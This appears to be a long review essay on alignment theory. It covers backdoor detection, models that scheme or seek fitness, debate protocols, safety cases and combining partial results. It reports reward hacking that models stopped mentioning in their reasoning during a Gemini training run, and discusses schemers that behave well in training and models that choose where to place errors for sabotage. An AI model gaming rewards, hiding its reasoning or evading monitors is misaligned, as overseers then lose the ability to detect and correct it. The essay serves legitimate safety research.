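With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of models is and, for neural networks, is similar to the number of parameters. If d were a million, the defender could win this reliably only if the altered model differed from the original on far fewer than one input in a million.

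The defence is to train several new models to imitate the suspect one and let them vote on the input. Because the strange behaviour is so rare, most of the new models never see it and so behave like the original, unmodified model. If the vote disagrees with the suspect model's output, the defender raises an alarm. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* argues that ε, the frequency of the strange behaviour, would probably be small enough in practice, since training would remove bad behaviour that occurred more often.

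A defender with realistic computing power is worse off because, under certain cryptographic assumptions, some models can contain a backdoor so well hidden that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. This is a worst-case result, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce exactly such a model. But researchers already find trained networks hard to interpret, so it is reasonable to worry about less perfect concealment.

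Some simpler models, such as decision trees, are easy to defend. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Christiano and colleagues show that, when all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to check how many questions led to the answer. This works because a tree of limited size needs an unusually long chain of questions to single out one rare input and treat it differently. ARC calls this a mechanistic defence because it relies on how the model computed its answer. Nobody has a comparable defence for language models.

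ARC acknowledges that the analogy with deception has a serious flaw. In the game, the trigger is chosen at random, but a deceptive model would choose when to misbehave. The voting defence might also fail, because training new models could produce the same deception. ARC thinks a mechanistic defence might carry over better to deception if it could detect the reasoning by which a model concludes that it is no longer in training.

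Even so, developers can draw two lessons about testing from these results. One is to check individual inputs while the model is running, because finding a backdoor by inspecting the model once in advance can be infeasible in the worst case. The other is to keep records of how training went. ARC hopes that these records could reveal deception that is invisible in the finished model, much as a secret key would make the backdoors hidden with it easy to find. Developers can do both now, but they still need a detector that works on large networks.

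### How training selects motivations

ARC's game starts with an altered model and does not address how likely training is to produce one. Recent work on that question is less mathematical. The strongest proposal is probably *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from late 2025. It represents training as a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what, in which motivations that lead to well-rewarded behaviour gain influence over how the finished model acts. The essay contains no theorem, so it is a partly formal threat model at best.

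Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from an organisation that works on AI control, describes three main kinds of motivation that could do as well as possible under this selection. Take a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for a good score from a reward model:

- A fitness-seeker wants that influence over the finished model, or something closely connected to it, such as a high reward.
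- A schemer wants something that the influence would let it achieve later. It writes good code so that training will preserve it.
- A kludge is a mixture of other motivations, perhaps a liking for tidy code and a habit of following instructions, that together happen to earn high reward.

All three could write the same code throughout training. As a simplified example, suppose that, before selection, a fitness-seeker is three times as likely as a schemer to emerge. Selection multiplies these odds by the ratio of the fitness-seeker's performance to the schemer's. If they always perform equally well, that ratio is 1, and the odds stay at 3 to 1 however long training lasts. The outcome then depends on which motivations networks learn most easily. Singular learning theory might one day help estimate how easily networks learn different motivations, but nobody has yet measured this.

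A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* correctly objects that counting possible motivations is worthless without an account of what neural networks tend to learn. There are vastly more possible schemers than fitness-seekers, because almost any long-term aim could give a schemer a reason to behave well in training, but that alone doesn't show that training is more likely to produce a schemer. The lack of such an account is also the main weakness of the option-keeping theorems as predictions about trained systems.

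*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a later piece by the same author, acknowledges that the original essay also left out how an AI's motivations might change when it reflects on them. A model could leave training with a harmless patchwork of motivations and then reason its way to a more consistent and more dangerous goal.

*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (Redwood Research, 2026) reports that misalignment in current models is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. It considers fitness-seekers safer than schemers in many ways, but says they could still disempower humanity, and proposes defences against them.

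This work gives developers good reason to change how they test models. One useful test would offer the model a high score for something its user plainly doesn't want. A fitness-seeker has a reason to take the score, while a model that cares about the user has a reason to refuse. A schemer might also refuse if it suspected a test, so refusing would not show that a model is safe.

According to Redwood Research, AI control began when people took the possibility of scheming seriously and asked what to do about it. Shah and colleagues now make control their second line of defence against misalignment. Informal reasoning about motivations has therefore probably influenced plans for advanced AI more than the theorems about rewards, power or backdoors have. That reasoning started from the systems developers were building, and its recommendations did not depend on knowing how likely scheming was.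 But deciding how to divide resources among the defences requires an estimate of that likelihood, which neither the theorems nor the causal graph can yet provide.

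## Separate threat models or one theory of agency

The formal models of reward hacking, power-seeking and backdoors each cover one kind of failure and make different assumptions. For example, the first power-seeking theorems assume an agent that always acts optimally, while ARC's backdoor game assumes nothing about the model's goals. A developer has to avoid all of these failures in a single system. Some theorists hope to do this by solving each problem separately and combining the solutions. Others think the problems have a common root and that only a general theory of agency will solve them.

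### The case for working piece by piece

Theorists can state a small problem exactly and hand it to a specialist who has never thought about AI risk. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built its alignment team's research agenda around this idea. The team looks for gaps in existing proposals, restates them as problems in fields such as complexity theory, and funds outside experts to work on them. It describes most of its open questions as "parallelizable and modular", meaning that a researcher can work on one without waiting for progress on the others or understanding the whole plan. The team thinks existing problems alone could let ten times as many theorists work on alignment.

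In one of these problems, people judge arguments between AI systems. Suppose the judges are wrong about a small share ε of questions, and nobody knows which ones. An AI that chooses what to ask them might favour questions they get wrong. The task is to design a procedure that reports uncertainty whenever errors on an ε share of the questions could change the final answer. A complexity theorist can work on this without any opinion about whether AI systems will have goals.

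Working on separate problems also limits the damage from a bad idea. One commenter on the agenda doesn't expect debate to work as an alignment method, but thinks many of the problems it raises would be useful to solve anyway.

The same commenter doubts that every piece will stay small. They argue that almost any error looks systematic in a detailed enough model of human judgement, and that a full account of when people judge well would be close to a solution to the whole alignment problem. Someone on the team's side replies that the procedure needs only a limit on how often people are wrong, not a theory of why, but concedes that this is still a big assumption about people.

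UK AISI also accepts that the connections between areas of alignment research are often hard to spot, and that the most useful thing to work on depends on what everyone else is doing. Its claim about modularity covers how people can state and solve the problems, not whether the solutions will fit together.

### The case for a single theory

Demski and Garrabrant divide their subject into four groups but warn readers not to take the division too seriously. They call the features of an embedded agent "very entangled". For example, an agent can improve itself because it is made of parts, and those parts can also come into conflict. A world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, so the world's size, which seems to be a problem about models, is also a problem about decisions.

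Goals and world models are also hard to separate. Suppose a machine is built to keep a room full of "caloric", the fluid chemists once thought heat was made of. When it learns that there is no such fluid, it has to revise its model of the world and work out what its goal now is. A theorist who studied only its beliefs would miss the second problem.

Demski and Garrabrant conclude that theorists are using the wrong basic concepts, because the usual account of a rational agent stops making sense once the agent is part of its world. They argue that researchers who start from a list of practical failures will be tempted to rely on shaky assumptions to get an answer, whereas those who start from their own confusion are more likely to go back and check. This is plausible, but it is a claim about researchers' habits, and entangled problems can sometimes be solved separately. Logical induction made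 progress on uncertainty about mathematics without settling what an agent should do in the five-and-ten problem.

Soares (2022) makes a different complaint about piecemeal work in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities start to generalise far beyond its training but its good behaviour does not. He reviews about a dozen proposals and argues that most don't address this. One proposal is to train a second model to report what the AI knows, so that it can warn of deception. After the turn, Soares says, the AI may think in concepts the second model can't read. If the second model does keep up, it has become just as capable as the AI, and developers need some other way to keep it honest.

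He responds similarly to Eric Drexler's idea of dividing AI into narrow services, arguing that either the services lack whatever makes intelligence powerful or one of them contains the entire alignment problem.

Soares wrote both sides of nearly all these exchanges and warns that he has probably misrepresented some of the plans. His argument also depends heavily on the sharp left turn. Anyone who expects more gradual change can hope to repair each method as it weakens. Soares does not expect much more evidence beforehand, so the behaviour of models since 2022 can do little to settle the disagreement. But if he is right, the sharp left turn would break most of the pieces, so it is no comfort that one can fail without the others.

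A list of threat models also includes only the failures that somebody has thought of. A general theory might cover others, much as Landauer's limit applies to memory devices that nobody has built, but it might also miss some. AIXI, for example, considers every computable environment but not the possibility that something in the environment will damage the agent's own machinery.

### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

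Vanessa Kosoy is trying to build a general theory of agents from learning theory, the mathematics of what a learner can achieve with a given amount of experience. Her main tool is infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alex Appel (Diffractor). Kosoy told the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021) that the framework is meant to deal with "non-realizability", the problem that the possibilities an embedded agent considers may not include the true world.

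An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set H of probability distributions, and it is correct as long as the truth lies somewhere in the set. It can therefore describe one feature of the world and leave the rest open. The agent then chooses the policy π with the best worst case:

max over π of [ min over μ in H of E(reward | π, μ) ].

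Suppose a gambler knows only that machine A pays out between 30% and 80% of the time and machine B between 45% and 55%. A Bayesian who treats every rate in each range as equally likely expects 55% from A and 50% from B, and so picks A. An infra-Bayesian agent compares the lowest rates, 30% and 45%, and picks B. It gives up some expected winnings to guarantee a payout rate of at least 45%.

The same mathematics applies to decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave behind an open box containing $1,000. A pessimistic agent might worry that the predictor will be wrong. Infra-Bayesian theorists remove this worry by stipulating that a wrong prediction would give the agent infinite reward, so the worst case always involves a correct one. Taking only the closed box is then worth $1 million, and taking both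 is worth $1,000. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa say that the framework leads naturally to a version of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have been best to choose in advance. They describe its applications to embedded agency and reflection as more speculative.

The agenda has produced theorems. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) is about an agent that makes repeated choices. Kosoy explains that each model in this setting links each decision to a convex set of probability distributions rather than a single one. The paper gives upper and lower bounds on the agent's regret, which here means how far its total reward falls short of what it could have guaranteed had it known the right model. The bounds are looser than in the classical case, and they concern how much experience the agent needs,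 not how much computation.

Researchers have also begun running experiments. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a working agent and compares it with a Bayesian one on four simple problems, each a choice between two machines with unknown payout rates. When both agents started from the same single set of beliefs, their choices and regret matched exactly, as the theory requires. The researchers then tested the agent under Knightian uncertainty, where it has no basis for assigning probabilities. Because the problems are very small, the results mostly confirm that the researchers implemented the mathematics correctly.

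None of this is yet a proof about alignment. In her 2023 overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy describes Physicalist Superimitation, a protocol designed to make an AI learn its user's values and act on them, but she calls it hypothesised. Also, the theorems are about learners that hold explicit hypotheses and plan for the worst case, and a trained transformer may do neither.

The agenda has brought parts of two of the four groups of questions, world models and decision theory, into one framework, which is more than most attempts at unification have managed. The agenda also has more well-defined open problems than researchers to work on them, so specialists could still divide the work under a unified theory. Time is a greater obstacle, since Soares guessed in 2022 that research like Kosoy's and Garrabrant's would need about a century, at the rate of the previous decade, to explain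 minds well enough to align them.

### When separate guarantees do not add up

The most serious objection to piecemeal work is that two correct results about separate failures may imply nothing about a system that could fail in both ways.

Suppose a coding model sometimes takes forbidden shortcuts, which it either mentions in its written reasoning or takes silently. One theorist proves that if training penalises every shortcut the model mentions, the model will take mentioned shortcuts on at most 1% of tasks. Another proves that if training never rewards or penalises the reasoning, the model will take silent shortcuts on at most 1% of tasks. A developer adds the two figures and concludes that the model takes shortcuts on at most 2% of tasks.

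| Training method | Openly mentioned shortcuts | Silent shortcuts | All shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise the reasoning | at most 1% | no limit proved | no limit proved |
| Leave the reasoning alone | no limit proved | at most 1% | no limit proved |

The developer can use either method but not both, and neither guarantees that the model will take silent shortcuts on at most 2% of tasks. With the penalty, the rate might be 30% without contradicting either theorem.

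Adding the probabilities of two failures gives an upper bound on the probability of either, P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B), even if one failure makes the other more likely. But both probabilities have to describe the same system. If the first theorem covers systems that satisfy assumption X and the second covers systems that satisfy Y, the sum is a valid bound only for systems that satisfy both, and in this case none do.

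A computer proof checker would not reveal the mistake. It would accept the theorem "if X and Y both hold, the model takes shortcuts on at most 2% of tasks", because anything follows from contradictory assumptions. The agent in the five-and-ten problem makes a similar mistake by relying on an "if" statement whose condition is false.

A common framework could help with this. In infra-Bayesianism, two partial descriptions of the world combine into the set of distributions that fit both, and if that set is empty, the descriptions conflict. Theorists could also find the conflict in the example without a theory of agency, by writing the two assumptions next to each other. Finding a conflict would be much harder if one theorem were about the curvature of the loss and the other about a model's goals, since nobody knows how to translate between the two.

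When developers layer defences, they multiply the error rates instead of adding them. As with ARC's estimates of rare catastrophes, this is valid only if the errors are independent, because a second monitor that misses the same attacks as the first adds no protection.

A capable model might even choose which mistakes to make. UK AISI notes that learning theory usually treats the remaining errors as randomly distributed, but in the worst case for safety, the model controls where they fall. Suppose a model gives a million answers, 100 of which could cause a disaster if wrong, and a theorem guarantees that at most 1% of the million are wrong. If the errors are random, about one of those 100 answers will be wrong. If the model chooses its errors, it can get all 100 wrong, because the theorem allows 10,000. Demski and Garrabrant had made the same point about a model that waits until training is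 over to misbehave, describing this as an error that can be "carefully placed to do the most damage".

This is the best argument for a theory of agency, because the model's aims connect failures that otherwise look unrelated. Researchers in AI control have an alternative even here. They assume that the model is trying to defeat the whole set of defences and ask how well it could do, so they don't need to know what it wants or why. But this assumption may lead a developer to restrict a harmless model as if it were hostile, and if a model is much more capable than its testers, nobody can be sure they have found the best attack.

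### Penalised reasoning in a Gemini training run

Google has observed a conflict much like the one between the two theorems. Developers often train models not to take shortcuts, and they also read the models' written reasoning to catch the shortcuts that remain. But reading the reasoning works only if the models keep writing down what they are doing.

In October, Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced Google's approach to safety for a new model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The accompanying report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning as well. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share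 of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and silent hacks increased from about 11 to about 46. Someone who counted only suspicious words would have seen a large improvement.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Google treats the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

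Both sides can use this example. It shows that one safety measure can undermine another that looks separate, as advocates of a unified theory would expect. But Google found the problem without a theory of agency, by measuring the reasoning and the solutions in the same run and comparing that run with another. Leaving the reasoning alone is also not enough to make it reliable. Cheng reports that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for that ability did not exist yet.

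### A portfolio of partial results

Resolution takes a position between the two camps. It identifies no single approach that is highly likely to succeed, so it proposes pursuing many and using partial success in one area to fill gaps left in another. For example, researchers working on heuristic arguments have produced conjectures that complexity theorists elsewhere may be able to settle. One team may also discover an obstacle that others have overlooked.

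A portfolio of approaches helps less if they would fail for the same reason. Suppose ten approaches each have a 10% chance of working, and one success is enough. If they are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that something like the sharp left turn defeats all of them, and that otherwise each has an independent 20% chance. Each approach still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to about 45%. With a hundred approaches, the chance would be almost 100% if they were fully independent, but could not exceed 50% if they shared this risk.

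Soares accepts the case for a portfolio of agendas. He says he would start to think the odds were favourable if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred "pretty-uncorrelated" agendas that each addressed the hard part, even if he doubted every one of them. He objects that most of the field's agendas don't address it. Resolution's approaches are more varied than those he criticised, but several of them assume that people can learn something about future models by studying current ones. If that assumption is wrong, all of those approaches would be weakened.

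Filling gaps is also more demanding than making many bets, because the parts have to work in the same system. Resolution could test whether they do by choosing two methods, writing down what each assumes, and predicting how often a model trained with both will fail. It would then train four models, one with each method, one with both and one with neither, and compare the results with the prediction. Google's comparison of two runs was a simple version of this. If several such predictions came true, they would be good evidence that partial results can support each other. If each team had its own theorems after two or three years but nobody had combined any of them in a single model, the portfolio would be a collection of separate projects.

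Testing every combination would soon become impractical, since ten methods make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Theorists could reduce the work by identifying which methods rely on the same assumption or on conflicting ones, and those combinations should be tested first. Some tests should also involve a model that tries to get around them. UK AISI suggests letting a red team, whose job is to attack a system, train bad goals into a model by methods it keeps secret. Other researchers then apply an alignment method and measure how much of the bad behaviour is left. Repeating this with two alignment methods at once would show whether the red team's model can exploit the gap between them.

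## Theory that fills gaps in safety cases

Researchers can check whether partial results fit together by writing out the whole argument that a system is safe and looking for missing steps. A safety case is such an argument, supported by evidence, for one system in one stated setting. Since 2025, UK AISI's alignment team has sketched safety cases for AI systems that nobody has built yet, and has found many of the problems it gives to outside experts this way.

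### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case breaks one broad claim, such as "this agent will not cause unacceptable harm in our datacentre", into smaller claims until there is evidence for each. An argument links each claim to its support. It might be the reason why several smaller claims together establish a larger one, or why a set of test results is convincing.

The author also lists defeaters, statements that would undermine the evidence if true. Suppose a developer claims that human judges rarely make systematic errors, and supports this by having them judge mathematical disputes with known answers. One defeater is that the judges may do worse on questions whose answers nobody can check.

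Earlier safety case sketches mostly argued that a model was too weak to do serious harm, or that outside safeguards would stop it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, ask how a developer could show that a model capable of serious harm won't cause it. Their main evidence is theory about a training method, which no earlier sketch had relied on.

### How debate works and how it can fail

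Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't check directly. Two systems argue for opposite answers, a person decides which has won, and training rewards the winner. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the example of a system that has written a large program and an opponent that claims one function returns the wrong value. The two systems trace the function step by step until they disagree only about which version of a library is installed, which a person can check quickly without understanding the program.

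If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. But perfect play may require unlimited computing power.

As Irving told 80,000 Hours, Beth Barnes ran experiments at OpenAI in which people debated physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. The experiments exposed the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can win with a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither side can locate. The honest debater can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere.

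For example, let N be the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that N is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater says that N is prime, divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of N into ten ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but neither can tell which. If the honest debater has to pick the false one, it will usually lose.

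### The 2025 debate sketch

The system in the sketch is a slightly superhuman language model that does AI research inside the company that built it. One copy advises the developers and can't run code. Another works in an offline datacentre. The developers send this second copy a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, and receive something like a research paper that would have taken a person one or two weeks. They use the paper only if it passes repeated debates about whether it is true, and then they reset the datacentre.

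The developer has to defend four claims. The table sorts the evidence that Buhl and colleagues would use to support them. Most of that evidence was still hypothetical in 2025.

| Claim | Proof or calculation | Experiment or expert judgement | Nothing yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the model to debate about as well as it can | Good debaters exist that don't need unrealistic computing power | Further training brings little improvement | The model has tried the strategies that would earn the most |
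| A model that debates well gives mostly correct answers | Debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every possible argument | Human judges make few systematic errors | Small errors along the way don't change the answer |
| The error rate stays low in use | | The company keeps training the model correctly during use | |
| A few errors can't cause unacceptable harm | How many bad actions the agent could take | How many it would need, according to experts | |

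The first gap in the last column arises because training can reward only what a model tries, so good results don't show that a model has explored its best strategies. Buhl and colleagues considered this a major gap. They also had little evidence that ordinary training would find good debaters, even if such debaters exist, other than that computers can quickly solve a much simpler type of game.

Debating well is only indirectly linked to being right. Nobody can check a superhuman system's answers against the truth, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process in which debaters write out every argument and counterargument and people judge every branch. An actual debate follows only one branch, much as one game of Go between strong players gives some evidence of who is better without covering every possible game.

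Even the full process might give wrong answers. Some true claims, such as that a research plan is promising, may be hard to defend step by step, and some false ones may be easy to defend if a debater changes the meaning of a word. For example, "safe" could mean "passed our tests" in one branch and "will do no harm" in another, and a judge who saw only one branch wouldn't notice.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make a strong safety argument this way with current techniques. But theorists can see from their sketch what to prove. In particular, the sketch needed a proof that some form of debate could overcome obfuscated arguments.

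### What prover-estimator debate proves

Brown-Cohen and colleagues supplied a proof by giving the debaters different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question and divides its argument into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator says how likely the subclaims are to be true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach something a person can judge.

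The prover's reward grows with the estimator's error, but only if the prover gets the direction of that error right. In the prime number example, the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and give each range a 10% chance. The prover will probably pick a range without one, so the estimator is off by only 0.1. If they divide that range into ten again, the estimator is off by 0.01. The prover gains little from its lie, and the estimator never has to find the factor.

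Honest provers need protection too, because an estimator could doubt every subclaim slightly and so reject a good argument. The proof therefore assumes that the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has up to an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies find this, ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies. If a conclusion requires all ten steps of a proof to be right, ρ is 10.

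The proof also assumes that an honest prover can correctly answer every subclaim it might face. If both assumptions hold and there are d levels of subclaims, an honest prover can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). For any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that limits its average reward to

P(correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where P(correct) is the share of questions it answers correctly and η can be made as small as desired by giving the estimator more computing power. A prover can't earn the full honest reward unless it is nearly always right.

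When an honest argument isn't stable, the protocol rejects it along with the dishonest ones. This makes the method less useful but not less safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could use a proof checker for mathematical subclaims, which often depend on every step being correct, and debate the rest.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding. It guarantees an error rate below 5ε if each assumption fails on at most a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions. To guarantee an error rate below one in 10,000, with ρ = 4 and three levels of subclaims, each assumption may fail on only about one question in 12.8 million. Real debates might be more accurate than the theorem guarantees, but that would need a separate explanation.

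Another difficulty is that the bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. The proof also constructs the estimator with a procedure that nobody can run, because each step requires the true answers. The proof therefore shows that a good estimator exists, but not how to train one.

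The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version is dated July 2026, over a year after the first. According to the paper's acknowledgements, Lean, a proof-checking language, exposed gaps in Irving's understanding of earlier proofs. A month before the correction, Irving told 80,000 Hours that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments. The theorem is best seen as a solution for stable arguments, and nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

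### What an asymptotic guarantee promises

Theorems like this are meant to support asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process will meet a specification given enough data, training time and model capacity. UK AISI favours these guarantees because experiments on current models may be too weak to establish safety, and a complete formal proof about a real system may be too hard.

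Developers can't use such a guarantee to work out how much training is enough or whether a particular run has had enough. According to Resolution, asymptotic guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and it doesn't aim to prove any for them. It plans to assume that training behaves in certain ways, prove what follows, and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can, partly using singular learning theory. Developers would still have to judge how far to trust a theorem's conclusion when its assumptions don't quite hold.

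They would also have to accept some errors. A system that gives a million answers and gets one in 10,000 wrong makes about 100 errors, which are probably tolerable in a research assistant if they fall at random. Sabotage that required ten particular answers to be wrong would then succeed by chance about once in 10^40 attempts, but a model that chose which answers to get wrong could use its 100 errors to commit ten such acts.

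Buhl and colleagues therefore assume the worst about every error. They require that, before the next reset, the agent can't take even the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. Suppose the agent gives its million answers over 100 runs and sabotage takes ten errors in one run. The agent can't succeed if it makes one error in each run, but the same average of one in 10,000 would also allow 100 errors in one run and none in the rest, so the developer needs a limit that holds for each run. The agent must also be unable to coordinate between runs, for example by tampering with the reset. An error rate low enough to rule all this out might be too low to measure by sampling. Estimating such rates is one use for ARC's work on low-probability estimation.

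### Debate as a way of learning

A proof about the best way to play doesn't show that a model will learn to play that way. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, one as the prover and one as the estimator, on questions about long passages of text. Larger language models judged the final subclaims. Instead of becoming more truthful, the debaters exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed nothing useful.

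Guan and Hou blame the failure on a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and argue that the models' small size doesn't fully explain it. This is hard to establish with models that small. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed even to produce a valid probability. Guan and Hou also trained it to give accurate probabilities rather than to win the game, which is not quite what the theorem describes. The experiment is a warning, but it is weak evidence about what the best models of late 2026 could learn.

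Larger models have had trouble too. Irving says their debates lose accuracy and break down after a few turns, whereas people can argue for hours. Earlier experiments reviewed by Buhl and colleagues found that debate helps judges when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, such as the contents of a passage, but this benefit had not carried over to debates where both have the same information. This matters because people may need debate most when an AI has the same information as they do and reasons about it better.

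Theorists have only recently started to study the learning problem. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models debaters who have to learn how the judge decides, one verdict at a time. In some cases, debaters who oppose each other never learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. This complicates the case for debate, which relies on opposition to expose lies, though Lechner and colleagues don't claim that cooperation is always better.

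They also show that wrong verdicts can multiply a learner's mistakes. For any d above 1, there are problems that a learner can master with d mistakes if every verdict is right. If k verdicts are wrong, every learner makes at least dk mistakes, up to a constant factor. Suppose d = 20 and a judge gets 100 of 10,000 debates wrong. Ignoring the constant, the learner makes about 2,000 mistakes, so a 1% error rate in judging becomes 20% in the answers. In ordinary online learning, by contrast, the learner's error rate can approach that of its feedback.

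These are worst cases, with wrong verdicts where they do the most damage, and random errors may do much less harm. But the worst cases make the sketch's claim about human judges harder to defend, because the developer needs to know both that systematic errors are rare and how much training could magnify them.

### The Alignment Project

UK AISI set up the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund outside research on problems like these. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The UK government announced the 60 funded projects in February 2026 and said they were in eight countries. The total funding was £27 million, slightly less than the figure Resolution gives, and £5.6 million of it came from OpenAI.

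UK AISI describes three of the projects. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. If the method works on large models, developers could better predict which solution training will find. That prediction is one of the weakest points in the debate sketch. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI.

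Bergemann and colleagues have already published work on the subject of their grant, probably one of the project's first results. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes this research as being about how to give an AI reasons to be honest and obedient when nobody knows its preferences or abilities. None of the three projects is an attempt to prove a missing step in the debate sketch, so the Alignment Project seems to have funded a broad range of alignment theory rather than work on a list of specific gaps.

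The grants are less than a year old, so it is too soon to expect much from academic theorists. UK AISI had planned a second round for summer 2026, but *The Alignment Project* page now says that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Resolution, where several of the project's team now work, does most of its research in-house.

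### Combining evidence

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), co-written by three of the debate sketch's four authors, describes a problem that the sketch largely leaves unaddressed. A company that uses AI agents to research whether its next model is safe could end up with a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if the agents aren't plotting anything. It might discover the error only after releasing the model.

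Much of this research involves judgements that people make unreliably, such as how well results from a small model apply to a larger one. If training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve of, the agents' remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Some will be mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might build a test for scheming and name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

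A more basic problem is that the conclusion could be wrong even if no paper contains a mistake. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a model is scheming and has ten papers, each of which halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that an assumption behind all ten is false, in which case they provide no evidence. The chance of scheming is then about 2.6%, or about 26 times higher.

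Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods, including debate, can't properly handle safety assessments because they treat an assessment as a chain of deductions instead of a set of related probabilities. The corrected prover-estimator protocol partly solves this problem, because its estimator gives a joint probability for all the subclaims at one level and can therefore represent connections among them. But the number of subclaims has to be small, and a safety assessment might draw on hundreds of papers with shared hidden assumptions.

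One proposal is to test new methods on questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't, to see whether the methods help the non-experts, particularly when the evidence is full of correlations. Another is to have agents regularly condense a large body of research into a few new experiments, which people could check more carefully.

Agents can already help with alignment research when success is easy to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested them on ten alignment failures, but it warns that the results may not extend to the kind of research that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

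### Safety cases from AI companies

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to producing safety cases, or similar documents, for future models that cross capability thresholds. Probably none of the safety cases or risk reports they published in 2025 or 2026 relies on a theorem about debate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) finds no documented case of a leading company using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production. A theorem about debate can't show that a model is safe if the model wasn't trained by debate.

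Irving believes that the companies plan to rely on some form of scalable oversight, in which models help supervise their successors. But he says nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that the companies' methods would keep working as models become superhuman.

Practical work on safety cases is also behind. Researchers have outlined a safety case based on AI control, which needs no theorem about training, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that nobody has demonstrated such a case in practice. Developers mostly have test results, such as Google's comparison of training runs for Gemini 4 Argon. A theorist who wants to influence a safety case in the next few years may therefore do best to work on how to interpret and combine such results, because companies already have to do this.

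### Whether the gaps depend on debate

Theorists who look for gaps in one safety case may adopt its assumptions. The commenter on UK AISI's agenda who doubts debate also points out that the team could have asked what would make ordinary human feedback work, or reinforcement learning with an explicit world model. Each question would have led to a different list of problems. The commenter also wants researchers to study how an AI could safely learn concepts that are too large to define in advance. A method that turns every gap into a well-defined problem will tend to leave out such concepts.

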